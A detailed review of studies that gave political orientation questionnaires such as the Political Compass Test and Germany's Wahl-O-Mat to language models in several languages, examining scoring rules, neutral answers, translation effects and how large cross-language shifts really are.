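# Political orientation tests of language models given in several languages

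## The questionnaires, their scoring and what counts as a shift

A political orientation test is a questionnaire that turns a person's answers to political statements into a position, either a point on a map of economic and social attitudes or a ranking of parties by how well their views match the person's. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have given such questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, and scored the answers as they would score a person's. The early tests mostly used English. In later tests, researchers gave the same model the same questionnaire in several languages and compared the results. If a chatbot scores further left in French than in English, it may be giving French and English speakers different political answers, or the French questionnaire may differ slightly from the English one.

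The two main kinds of questionnaire turn answers into numbers differently, so how large a difference must be to deserve attention depends on which kind is used.

### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass is a website that the journalist Wayne Brittenden launched in December 2000. Visitors respond to 62 statements by choosing strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) sort the statements by topic: 7 concern one's country and the world, 14 the economy, 18 personal social values, 12 the wider society, 5 religion and 6 sex. One of the economic statements is that globalisation, if inevitable, should serve humanity before it serves transnational corporations.

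The website computes two coordinates from the answers, each between -10 and +10. On the economic axis, negative values are left and positive values right. On the social axis, negative values are libertarian and positive values authoritarian. "Libertarian" here means preferring personal freedom to obedience, regardless of views on markets. One unit on either axis is called a compass point. A respondent with two negative coordinates is in the libertarian-left quarter of the map.

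The site offers the test in fourteen languages: Bulgarian, Czech, English, French, German, Italian, Persian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Slovenian, Spanish and Turkish. This is a large part of its appeal for multilingual research, since researchers don't have to translate the 62 political statements themselves.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note that nothing ties the centre of the map, (0, 0), to the average opinion of any real population, and that, as far as they know, the statements and their weights have hardly changed since 2001. A coordinate of -5 gives a model's position on a fixed scale, so it does not measure how far the model is from the median voter in France or Turkey.

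### How answers become coordinates

The website does not publish its scoring rule, so Debevc and colleagues inferred it by submitting 372 complete sets of random answers and recording the resulting coordinates. They fitted a linear model to 322 of the sets and tested it on the remaining 50, where its predictions were typically off by 0.003 compass points. The rule is therefore effectively additive, meaning that each answer contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other answers.

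Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write the rule out in full, taking it from Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, an early test of ChatGPT. Every statement has four weights on its axis, one for each possible answer. The scorer looks up the weight of the chosen answer, adds up the weights of all statements on that axis, and rescales:

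economic coordinate = (sum of economic item weights) / 8 + 0.38

social coordinate = (sum of social item weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

The divisors scale the sums to the range from -10 to +10. The added constants have no political content of their own. For example, raising all four weights of one economic item by 8 and lowering the constant by 1 would leave every respondent's coordinate unchanged. Outsiders can recover only the differences between the weights of an item's answers, but scoring requires nothing more.

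Reconstructions of the scoring differ slightly in which statements they assign to each axis. Debevc and colleagues find that 18 statements affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and one, about restricting monopolies in a free market, affects neither. They checked by hand on the website that the answer to that statement doesn't change the coordinates. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use the same split. Gurgurov and colleagues count 17 economic and 45 social items, with the same divisors and constants. Apart from the statement with no weight, the two counts disagree about one item, so the disagreement can explain only a small part of any difference between studies.

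The number of items matters more, because it determines how far one answer can move a score. In the reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues, changing the answer to an economic item from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 compass points on average (range 0.75 to 1.38). The same change on a social item moves the social score by 0.47 (range 0.36 to 0.57). The items have similar raw weights, averaging about nine units on both axes before the economic total is divided by 8 and the social total by 19.5. An economic answer counts for more because there are fewer economic items to fill an axis of the same length.

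Suppose a model gives the same answers in English and French to all but three of the 62 statements. Those three are economic, and the model strongly disagrees with them in English but strongly agrees in French. If all three changes move the score to the right, the model scores about 3.3 points further right in French, a sixth of the whole axis. Three such reversals on social statements would move its score by only 1.4 points. Milder changes, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", have smaller effects, but many of them in the same direction can produce an equally large shift.

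Agreement moves the economic score one way on nine items and the other way on nine, but the social items split 12 to 31. A respondent who strongly disagrees with everything therefore stays at about zero on the economic axis but ends up more than four points from the centre on the social one. If a model is more inclined to agree with statements in one language than in another, that alone can produce a social shift.

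Debevc and colleagues also calculate how scores would vary if a respondent picked every answer at random. With their weights, the scores would average zero on both axes, with a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, or standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.2 compass points. The difference between two such tests would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points on the economic axis and 1.8 on the social axis.

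Chat models do not answer at random in widely spoken languages, so these figures are an upper bound on the noise in their scores. The figures matter for weak models and for languages a model handles badly. A model that scores -5 in English and answers at random in Slovenian would average near zero in Slovenian, which could be misread as a five-point shift to the right. A score near the centre can come from moderate answers, from strong answers that cancel out, or from a failure to understand the statements.

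Repeating a test and averaging the scores reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct for a poorly translated statement, which pushes every run the same way. Motoki and colleagues gave ChatGPT the questionnaire 100 times and found that its position varied widely, with some runs falling on opposite sides of an axis. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, found steadier results. Across ten runs of each of eleven political tests, chat models' scores had a median variation of 6.7 percent of their mean.

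In English, these tests mostly place chat models on the libertarian left. Rozado's 24 chat models, tested around the start of 2024, averaged -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis. Motoki and colleagues found that ChatGPT's default answers correlated at 0.96 with the answers it gave when impersonating an average Democrat. The five newer models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested have not moved back to the centre, and GPT-5.2 scored -5.7 and -6.1 in English.

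### Voting advice applications

Several European countries have voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, which show voters which parties they agree with. Editors select statements about the issues in a particular election, the parties or candidates state their positions, and the user answers the same statements. The program then computes a party agreement score, the percentage match between the user's answers and each party's. Some applications, such as the Dutch Kieskompas, also plot the user and the parties on a map of political positions.

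The exact formula varies. One common rule gives two points when user and party take the same position, one point when they are a step apart (one neutral, the other for or against), and none when they are opposed. The score is the share of the possible points. An invented questionnaire with four statements shows how it behaves when a model changes one answer between languages:

| Statement | Model in English | Model in French | Party A | Party B |
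|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | disagree | agree | disagree |
| 2 | disagree | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| 3 | neutral | neutral | agree | neutral |
| 4 | agree | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Agreement with model in English | | | 5 of 8 = 62.5% | 4 of 8 = 50% |
| Agreement with model in French | | | 3 of 8 = 37.5% | 6 of 8 = 75% |

Party A comes first in English and Party B in French because of a single statement. Real questionnaires are longer, so one statement matters less. With 30 statements, completely reversing one answer moves a party's score by at most 3.3 percentage points and the gap between two parties by at most 6.7. That can still swap two parties that are nearly level, so a change in the top-ranked party is weak evidence of a shift unless the percentages have also moved substantially.

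These scores have a practical advantage over compass coordinates because they compare a model with parties that people vote for, for example by placing it closer to the Greens than to the Christian Democrats. The compass origin refers to nothing outside the test. However, party scores depend on the election. If the editors pick ten statements on climate policy and two on taxes, a model with firm views on climate will match the parties that share them. Parties also agree with one another on many issues, so a high score with one often comes with high scores for its neighbours. Under the rule above, a model that answers "neutral" throughout gets at least 50 percent with every party, which is as meaningless as the central compass score such answers can produce.

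Rozado's eleven tests included one questionnaire of this type, from the American website iSideWith, in its US and UK editions. The chat models agreed significantly more with the Democratic and Green parties than with the Republican and Libertarian parties, and more with Labour than with the Conservatives. These results are consistent with the compass results, but they come only from tests in English.

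### Measuring a shift between languages

A language shift is the difference between a model's scores on the same questionnaire in two languages. For party agreement scores one subtracts the percentages, party by party. For the Political Compass Test, Levy Yeyati and colleagues give a precise version. They run the questionnaire several times in each language and average the weight that each item contributes. Then they subtract one language from the other, item by item, sum the differences over an axis and divide by 8 or 19.5:

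shift = (sum of item differences between the two languages) / 8 on the economic axis, or / 19.5 on the social axis

The constants 0.38 and 2.41 cancel in the subtraction, and the result is in compass points. The sum includes only items with a valid answer in both languages.

A model can get the same score in two languages while answering individual items differently, because the differences can cancel out in the sum. Suppose a model's French answers differ from its English ones on three economic items, by +9, -6 and -3 units of weight. The differences add up to zero, so the score does not shift, although a user asking about those three subjects in French would get different replies from one asking in English. If the differences were +9, +6 and -3, the shift would be 1.5 points. A study that reports only the coordinates can therefore miss disagreements that an item-by-item comparison would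 catch.

When a researcher switches a test from English to French, the model draws on training data that differ in amount and content. The wording of the statements changes too. Official translations aim at the same meaning, but a milder verb or a term with other associations can make a statement easier to accept. Researchers can test how much this matters by swapping in another translation. The instructions that accompany the statements must also be translated. The Political Compass website supplies no instructions for chatbots in Persian or Polish, so Gurgurov and colleagues ran their English prompts through the translation programs DeepL and Google Translate. A single test in a second language can therefore combine a professional translation of the statements with a machine translation of the instructions.

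Some answers are unusable because the model refuses or its reply matches none of the listed options. Most studies use a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of those options. Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked for a single digit and got 3,711 usable answers from 3,720 planned requests. Eight of the nine missing answers were due to a provider's rate limits. Unusable answers were more common in Rozado's tests, where a second model sorted the replies into the permitted answers. On average, 11 percent of chat models' replies were invalid. For GPT-4 the figure was 33 percent, mostly because it declined to express a political preference. Rozado repeated each failed question up to ten times.

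The rate of unusable answers can also vary by language within one model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, Gurgurov and colleagues report 0.5 unusable answers in English and 29.3 in Russian. These figures are given as percentages in their text and labelled as counts in their table, but either way the Russian score is based on fewer answers. If a program leaves missing items out of the sum, the coordinate shifts by an amount that depends on which items are missing, so the coordinates for two languages with different gaps will differ even if all the remaining answers agree. Comparing only the items answered in both languages, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues do, removes this artefact.

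### A different disposition or a different measurement

Researchers disagree about what a shift means even when it is large, stable over repeated runs and not the result of missing answers. Gurgurov and colleagues take such differences as signs of "language-specific political behavior", in which the model leans one way in Turkish and another in English, perhaps because of the text it was trained on in each language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues take them as a property of the measurement. On their account, a test in French yields a result for that model, language and version of the questionnaire, and the model may have no political position that is independent of language. Debevc and colleagues also lean towards measurement, and describe language as one of several factors that make the coordinates drift.

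Psychologists and survey researchers have long studied measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group or language. Without it, a gap between two groups of respondents may come from the groups or from the questions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues check whether their conclusions hold under other translations and wordings, but they do not attempt a formal test of invariance, which uses a statistical model of the trait behind the answers.

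A statistically significant difference between languages can still come from a skewed translation. Gurgurov and colleagues asked each question with eleven paraphrased prompts per language and found many pairs of languages whose scores differed by more than the spread among the paraphrases. That rules out chance variation in the prompt. But all eleven prompts in a language use the same official translation of the 62 statements, so a skewed translation of one statement would distort all eleven results in the same way.

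Motoki and colleagues argue that the psychometric quality of the Political Compass Test matters little for their study because each question serves as its own control. They compare ChatGPT's default answer to each question with its answer to the same question when playing a Democrat or a Republican. This defence works within one language, but a comparison between English and French lacks that control unless the translated question is equivalent to the original.

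The distinction may matter little to someone who uses a chatbot only in French, provided that the chatbot's ordinary answers differ in the way its test answers do, but it matters a great deal for claims about where a model stands politically in each language. A real difference in disposition should reappear in the same direction with a new translation and with different political questions. That may not always happen, because even in English the choice of test affects the result. Most of the chat models that scored left of centre on nearly all of Rozado's tests scored as centrists on one of them, the Nolan Test.

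## German and Dutch party questionnaires, asked in more than one language

### ChatGPT in 2023

*The Political Ideology of Conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) reports one of the first political tests of a chatbot to vary the language. It appeared in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers gave ChatGPT 630 statements from the German and Dutch voting advice applications Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer and from the Political Compass Test. A Wahl-O-Mat has only 38 statements and the Political Compass Test 62, so the total presumably counts rewordings and repeats.

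On the German questionnaire, ChatGPT came closest to the Greens, followed closely by the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Left Party, according to Hartmann's university, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023). The Dutch questionnaire gave a similar result. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) summarizes the study and reports that the model scored around -7 on the economic axis and -5 on the social axis of the Political Compass Test.

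Hartmann and his colleagues then reversed the order of the answer options, changed the level of formality, negated the statements and translated the prompts into Spanish. The left-libertarian result held in English, German, Dutch and Spanish. There is little evidence that it is robust across languages, though later papers cite it as such. The researchers typed the prompts into the chat window by hand and, according to Röttger and colleagues, ran each variation once. ChatGPT's position varied widely when Motoki and colleagues repeated their test in English, so a shift of a point or two in a single Spanish run could be chance. Comparing the German and Dutch results doesn't isolate the effect of language either, because the two questionnaires contain different statements and parties.

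Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023), in *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT a test from the website IDRLabs in English and Japanese. Its answers were mostly neutral in English and mostly clear in Japanese, but its overall position hardly changed. In Japanese it scored 11.1 percent left and 8.3 percent liberal, close to the centre, so its clear answers must largely have cancelled each other out. Fujimoto and Takemoto concluded that ChatGPT was less biased than earlier work had suggested, though not free of bias.

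### The neutral option

Unlike the Political Compass Test, the Wahl-O-Mat offers a neutral answer, and much of the disagreement between the German studies comes from how often models choose it. The Wahl-O-Mat uses the common scoring rule, which gives half a match when only the model or only the party is neutral. With 38 statements, a full match is worth 2.6 percentage points of party agreement and a half match 1.3. A difference of about three points between two languages can therefore come from one reversed answer, or from two answers that moved between neutral and a clear position.

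Neutral answers move a model's scores with all parties towards 50 percent. Suppose a model answers seven statements neutrally in one language and clearly in another, and that the Greens and the far-right AfD hold opposite positions on all seven. If the clear answers all match the Greens, the model's agreement with the Greens is 9.2 points higher in the second language and its agreement with the AfD is 9.2 points lower. The gap between the two parties grows by more than 18 points, although the model has not reversed any answer. A real change of direction would lower agreement with left-wing parties and raise it with right-wing parties, or the other way round.

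For a person, "neutral" is a considered middle position, and someone with no view can skip the statement, as tuenews' *Decision-making aid for the Bundestag election* explains. Researchers who test models usually offer only "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", so they also have to count evasions as "neutral". *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024), which tested six commercial models in German only, recorded every refusal as neutral. Each refusal therefore counts as half a match with every party that took a side on the statement.

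In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's federal election of February 2025. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the same company's R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is built on Meta's Llama. The prompt asked whether the model had a neutral, favourable or unfavourable view of a statement and told it to answer clearly. DeepSeek V3 at first replied that it was neutral because an AI cannot give personal opinions. It answered once the researchers told it to assume the role of a voter, and its agreement with the SPD was 86 percent. The researchers sometimes had to ask GPT-4o to behave like a human.

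Averaged over the three models and five runs of each, agreement was 79 percent with the Greens, 77 percent with the SPD and 76 percent with the Left. It was 47 percent with the centre-right CDU/CSU, 45 percent with the liberal FDP and 28 percent with the AfD. The models themselves chose which statements to count double as important, an option the Wahl-O-Mat offers, so these scores aren't directly comparable with unweighted ones. The paper's appendix lists the statements in German and English, but Dormuth and colleagues report no comparison between the languages. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation over five runs was 11.8 points for the Left and 10.2 for the CDU/CSU, against 1.7 for the SPD. At least for that model and scoring, agreement with the Left or the CDU/CSU could easily differ by ten points between two runs in the same language.

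### The 2024 European election in German and English

Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, compared German and English. They gave the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2024 European election to five open models, which anyone can download: Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, and two sizes each of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. (The number in "7B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.) The Wahl-O-Mat exists only in German. The paper prints an English version of every statement but doesn't name the translator.

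The prompt described the model as an honest bot that gives its opinion on political statements. The statement followed, with an instruction to answer "Yes", "Neutral" or "No" without explanation. To prevent refusals, the researchers added "My opinion in one word:" after the marker that ends the user's turn, so the model continued from that phrase as if it had written it.

Most models answered neutrally more often in English than in German. Llama 2 7B gave neutral answers to almost every statement in English, and the Wahl-O-Mat could not compute party scores for it, but it gave only a few neutral answers in German. Mistral 7B was never neutral in German and never rejected a statement in English. The paper reports that Llama 3 70B, the largest and newest model, was never neutral in either language, so its scores should show the effect of changing the language with almost no influence from neutral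 answers.

The agreement scores barely differed between German and English. Agreement with the Greens was 88.2 percent in German and 86.8 percent in English, and agreement with the Pirate Party was 86.8 and 85.5 percent, a difference of half a match in each case. Agreement with the AfD was 21.1 percent in German and 17.1 percent in English, a difference of three half matches. But if a model never answers neutrally, its score can change only by full matches, so the researchers probably entered at least one of its answers as neutral in one of the two languages.

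The smaller Llama 3 8B shifted much more. Its agreement with the SPD rose from 63.2 percent in German to 72.4 percent in English. Its agreement with the satirical party Die PARTEI rose from 64.5 to 78.9 percent, an increase equal to eleven half matches. Rettenberger and colleagues describe its German answers as similar to those of Llama 2 7B, which took few neutral positions, and in English Llama 3 8B was never neutral. The loss of neutral answers is therefore not enough to explain the change, which probably includes some complete reversals. The test was run only once, with an untested translation, so it is unclear whether the reversals would recur.

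### The 2025 federal election and the 3.5-point shift

The same research group repeated the comparison a year later with the statements for the federal election. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested the five earlier models and two newer ones, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and the low-cost model s1, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Native German speakers translated the statements by hand. The allowed answers were again yes, neutral and no, but the prompt now asked the model to put its answer between two tags instead of completing a phrase. The researchers classified by hand any reply that did not fit.

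The table below shows party agreement scores in German and English, in percent. The last column is an index of how far left of centre each model stands, recomputed here from the party scores.

| Model (German → English) | Left | SPD | Greens | CDU/CSU | AfD | Left index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 32B | 64.5 → 65.8 | 65.8 → 64.5 | 68.4 → 72.4 | 47.4 → 46.1 | 36.8 → 27.6 | 13.0 → 17.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4 → 63.2 | 69.7 → 61.8 | 67.1 → 61.8 | 51.3 → 43.4 | 38.2 → 38.2 | 13.4 → 12.7 |
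| Llama 3 70B | 77.6 → 78.9 | 65.8 → 69.7 | 73.7 → 69.7 | 39.5 → 38.2 | 26.3 → 25.0 | 22.8 → 24.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.2 → 56.6 | 63.2 → 57.9 | 57.9 → 55.3 | 52.6 → 52.6 | 50.0 → 52.6 | 5.1 → 2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 71.1 → 65.8 | 69.7 → 69.7 | 72.4 → 69.7 | 46.1 → 51.3 | 38.2 → 40.8 | 15.0 → 11.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 63.2 → 65.8 | 61.8 → 59.2 | 59.2 → 59.2 | 46.1 → 32.9 | 48.7 → 40.8 | 8.0 → 14.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4 → 75.0 | 71.1 → 73.7 | 71.1 → 76.3 | 47.4 → 39.5 | 34.2 → 28.9 | 16.9 → 21.5 |
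| Average | 68.0 → 67.3 | 66.7 → 65.2 | 67.1 → 66.4 | 47.2 → 43.4 | 38.9 → 36.3 | 13.5 → 15.0 |

Three of these scores are given here as 65.79 percent. The paper prints 62.79, which looks like a misprint because 38 statements cannot produce that value and the paper's own averages fit 65.79.

In every model and both languages, each of the three left-of-centre parties in parliament scores higher than the CDU/CSU or the AfD. Average agreement with all three is slightly lower in English, but the index moves left because agreement with the CDU/CSU and the AfD falls further. Volt gains two or three points in English and the Animal Protection Party one or two, though neither has seats in parliament. Exler and colleagues conclude that English leads to higher agreement with left-leaning parties, but the averages for the three in parliament don't support this.

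*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), a study of Swiss votes, cites Exler and colleagues for a shift of "3.5 points" between German and English. These are percentage points on the index, not compass points or percentage points of party agreement. To compute the index, Exler and colleagues divide the seats of an imaginary parliament among the five parties in proportion to the model's agreement with each. They number the parties by their place in the chamber: -1 for the Left, -0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. The index is the average of these numbers over all seats, written as a percentage to the left of centre. Because the Greens count as the exact centre, a model that agrees more with them moves towards zero.

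One reversed answer can move the index by almost 3 points if the three left-of-centre parties take one side of the statement and the other two take the opposite side. The average shift of 3.5 points is therefore equivalent to a net change of little more than one such reversal in 38 answers. This average ignores direction; four models moved left in English and three moved right, Llama 3 8B only slightly, and the average position moved left by 1.5 points. The largest shift, 6.8 points for Llama 2 7B, came mainly from lower agreement with the two parties on the right. Agreement with the CDU/CSU fell by 13 points and with the AfD by 8, equivalent to five and three full matches.

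The figure for the ordinary party scores is similar by coincidence. Agreement with the five parties in the table changed by an average of 3.8 percentage points, or about three half matches, again ignoring direction.

### Whether models take stronger positions in German

On the European questionnaire, most models were more decisive in German. Exler and colleagues report the reverse on the federal questionnaire, where models gave about seven more neutral answers each in German than in English. s1 gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. Llama 3 8B gave more than 20 in German and none in English, although it had given few neutral answers in German a year earlier, on different statements. If models had a stable tendency to be more decisive in German, it should have appeared in both studies.

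Some of the counts may be unreliable. Exler and colleagues also report more than 20 neutral answers in German for Llama 3 70B, which is inconsistent with their party scores. Each neutral answer counts as at least half a match with every party, so 21 of them would result in at least 27.6 percent agreement with the AfD, but the table lists 26.3 percent. Either the count for at least this model is wrong, or the scores come from a different set of answers.

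In 2025 the English prompt also told the model never to explain itself, but the German prompt had no such instruction. A ban on explanations could make a model less likely to hedge, or it could have no effect. The study cannot separate this from the effect of language, because every English test included the ban and no German test did. The 2024 and 2025 tests also used different statements, and the 2024 prompt made the model complete a phrase.

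Exler and colleagues interpret the neutral answers as a sign of political preference because the left index changes with them. But the index would also change if a model kept its views and only hedged more in one language. Several rows of the table fit this simpler explanation. In English, s1 dropped its neutral answers, and the gap between its agreement with the Left and with the AfD widened from 28 to 38 points. DeepSeek R1 tended to answer neutrally in English, and its gap narrowed from 33 to 25 points. Mistral answered all but three English statements neutrally, and its scores with these five parties were between 52 and 58 percent.

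Llama 3 8B fits the pattern less well. It no longer gave neutral answers in English, yet its agreement with the AfD stayed the same and its agreement with the other four parties fell. On average, the models rejected seven more statements in English, which is about equal to the drop in neutral answers, so they may have been more likely to reject statements whatever their content. Whether that moves a score left or right depends on how the editors worded the statements.

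A third comparison again suggests that models answer more decisively in German. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper published in December 2025, Kurtulus and Kruspe gave the same federal questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's chat model and xAI's Grok 3 mini, though they tested Grok only in English. One of the researchers translated the statements. The prompts were worded closely alike in both languages and asked for agree, neutral or disagree, and each model answered every statement 100 times. Unlike the Wahl-O-Mat, Kurtulus and Kruspe counted only identical answers as agreement, so a neutral answer earned no points with a party that agreed or disagreed. They counted refusals as mismatches.

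| Party (German → English, percent) | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 84 → 58 | 63 → 39 |
| SPD | 76 → 55 | 71 → 42 |
| Left | 66 → 58 | 61 → 37 |
| FDP | 45 → 34 | 29 → 26 |
| CDU/CSU | 45 → 26 | 50 → 24 |
| AfD | 26 → 11 | 26 → 11 |

These differences are far larger than those in the other two studies, yet both models agree less with every party in English, from the Left to the AfD. A shift to the left or right would have raised agreement with some parties and lowered it with others. Kurtulus and Kruspe suggest that German wording brings the models closer to how the parties talk about issues. More neutral answers in English would be a simpler explanation, because under their scoring a neutral answer can't fully match any party that takes a position.

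In English, GPT-3.5 matched the Greens on 22 of the 38 statements and the AfD on 4, so it matched neither party on at least 12. DeepSeek matched neither on at least 19. In German, GPT-3.5 matched the Greens on 32 statements and the AfD on 10, so it must have matched both on at least 4. The two parties take opposite sides on most issues, so a model that answered clearly would usually match one of them. Some of the unmatched answers may be clear positions that neither party shares, but these probably don't account for all 12 or 19.

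Random variation cannot explain the drop either. Over the 100 runs, GPT-3.5's answers varied noticeably on only one statement in English and four in German, and DeepSeek's varied even less. The English translation could have contributed, since nobody tested a second version. If Kurtulus and Kruspe had counted neutral answers as half matches, as the Wahl-O-Mat does, much of the gap between the languages would probably have disappeared. Each answer that became neutral in English would then have lowered the model's match with a party by 1.3 points instead of 2.6 if the model had agreed with that party in German, and raised it by 1.3 points if it had disagreed.

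## The Political Compass Test in its fourteen official translations

Two studies used all fourteen official versions of the Political Compass Test, so they needed no new translations of the statements, unlike the comparisons based on the Wahl-O-Mat. One study tested two commercial chatbots, and the other tested seven open models.

### ChatGPT and Gemini on their websites

Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc (2025), in *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They entered each statement on the chatbots' websites and asked for one of the four options. They assumed that ChatGPT always gives the same reply to the same input, so they apparently recorded only one answer per statement. They gave Gemini each statement seven times and kept the most frequent answer.

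| Language | ChatGPT economic | ChatGPT social | Gemini economic | Gemini social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | -4.13 | -5.49 | -5.88 | -5.28 |
| Bulgarian | -3.38 | -3.38 | -5.00 | -4.56 |
| Czech | -1.50 | -3.03 | -4.38 | -4.67 |
| French | -2.25 | -2.31 | -2.25 | -3.44 |
| German | -2.13 | -3.64 | -4.00 | -3.95 |
| Italian | -4.38 | -5.13 | -4.75 | -4.67 |
| Persian | 0.25 | 2.26 | -3.00 | -3.33 |
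| Polish | -3.63 | -3.85 | -3.38 | -4.05 |
| Portuguese | -4.13 | -4.67 | -4.88 | -4.87 |
| Romanian | -4.38 | -4.21 | -5.63 | -4.87 |
| Russian | -3.63 | -4.56 | -4.25 | -4.26 |
| Slovenian | -2.63 | -3.38 | -3.88 | -4.82 |
| Spanish | -5.88 | -4.72 | -4.75 | -4.72 |
| Turkish | -3.63 | -3.18 | -5.63 | -4.31 |

Every score except ChatGPT's in Persian is on the libertarian left. Both chatbots score most libertarian in English. Gemini also scores furthest left in English, but ChatGPT scores further left in Spanish, Italian and Romanian than in English.

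Some of the shifts are large. Gemini scores 3.6 points further right in French than in English, which is equivalent to completely reversing its answers to at least three economic statements. ChatGPT scores 1.9 points further right and 3.2 points less libertarian in French than in English. In Spanish, ChatGPT scores 1.8 points further left than in English, while Gemini scores 1.1 points further right. Excluding Persian, the two chatbots' scores across the languages correlate at 0.51 on the economic axis and 0.66 on the social axis. A language that moves one chatbot to the right therefore tends to move the other the same way, but there are many exceptions.

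The largest shift in the study is ChatGPT's move of 7.8 points towards the authoritarian end in Persian. Yuksel and colleagues attribute it to the structure of Persian and a shortage of Persian training text. But ChatGPT seems to have agreed with nearly everything. On what appears to be a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), its Persian answers average between 2.67 and 3.00 in each of the test's six topics. Uniform agreement moves the social score away from zero but not the economic one. ChatGPT's Persian score fits this pattern, so it is poor evidence of authoritarian views.

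Yuksel and colleagues also sorted the languages with k-means clustering, a method that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to the centre of its group. They report these groups:

- **ChatGPT:** English, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian and Spanish; Czech, French, German and Slovenian; Bulgarian, Polish, Russian and Turkish; Persian alone.
- **Gemini:** English, Romanian and Turkish; Bulgarian, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish; German, Polish and Russian; Czech and Slovenian; French and Persian.

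The group centres printed in the paper fit a slightly different grouping, in which Romanian joins Turkish for ChatGPT and Russian joins Czech and Slovenian for Gemini. Under either grouping, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish stay together for both chatbots, as do Czech and Slovenian, but the chatbots' groups otherwise have little in common.

The paper attributes the Romance languages' similar scores to their similar structure and plentiful training text, and the more distant scores of Persian and Turkish to a lack of such text. But French, also a Romance language with plenty of text, is 4.4 points from Spanish in ChatGPT and 2.8 in Gemini, and Turkish is only one point from English in Gemini.

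Yuksel and colleagues found that answers on personal values and religion differed most between the clusters, and that economic answers differed least for Gemini. However, they compared average levels of agreement, which can stay the same even when a chatbot moves far to the right by agreeing with more right-wing economic statements and fewer left-wing ones.

The study's main weakness is that it does not measure chance variation in ChatGPT's answers. Motoki and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT's position varied widely when they repeated the test, which contradicts the assumption that its replies are fixed. For Gemini, keeping the most frequent of seven answers reduces noise but hides how often the answers disagreed. Gemini could also look up current web pages, so its answers may have depended on what it found that day.

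The wording of the instruction given with the statements may also cause some of the shifts. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, a version of GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 and -1.9 in English when the prompt asked how it "perceives" each statement, and -3.2 and -4.4 when the prompt told it to state its opinion. This difference is about as large as the one between ChatGPT's English and German scores in the table. Yuksel and colleagues used one instruction per language, and two translations of an instruction can easily differ as much as those two English phrases. They also changed "pornographic" to "sexual" in one statement because it went unanswered, but a single social statement can move a score by only about half a point.

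### Seven open models and eleven prompts

Gurgurov and colleagues dealt with the problem of the instruction by varying it. They tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), three of Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B, 14B and 32B) and two of Aya Expanse (8B and 32B), which Cohere built for multilingual use. Each model answered the whole questionnaire eleven times in each language, with a different opening phrase each time, such as "What is your view on the following proposition:" or "Give your verdict on the following proposition:". The 62 statements kept their official wording. This produced almost 67,000 answers. The models' output was partly random, so the spread over the eleven runs reflects both the phrasing and chance.

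In all three families, the larger models score further left and more libertarian. Aya 8B's scores in different languages are scattered across several quadrants of the compass, while almost all of Aya 32B's cluster tightly in the left-libertarian quadrant. Llama 70B scores clearly further into that quadrant than the more centrist Llama 8B, and Qwen 32B scores further into it than the two smaller Qwen models. Scores in English are usually among the most left-libertarian, especially for the larger models.

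Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian shift less in this direction or not at all. In Aya 8B, Turkish is on the authoritarian right, and in Aya 32B it moves towards the centre but stays outside the main cluster. Turkish and Slovenian are also among the most centrist languages in Llama 70B. Gurgurov and colleagues show these positions only in plots, so the shifts are hard to compare exactly with those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

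A separate experiment shifted Llama 8B's answers to the left or right by adding a direction derived from English political texts to the model's internal activations. The same direction also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

### How many answers were unusable

The figures for unusable answers are counts, as the paper's table labels them, although its text treats them as percentages. Several entries in the table are 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If exactly one of the eleven runs contained one unusable answer, the average count would be 0.09 and the standard deviation 0.30. As percentages of the 62 statements, these would be 0.15 and 0.49, which would not round to the printed values.

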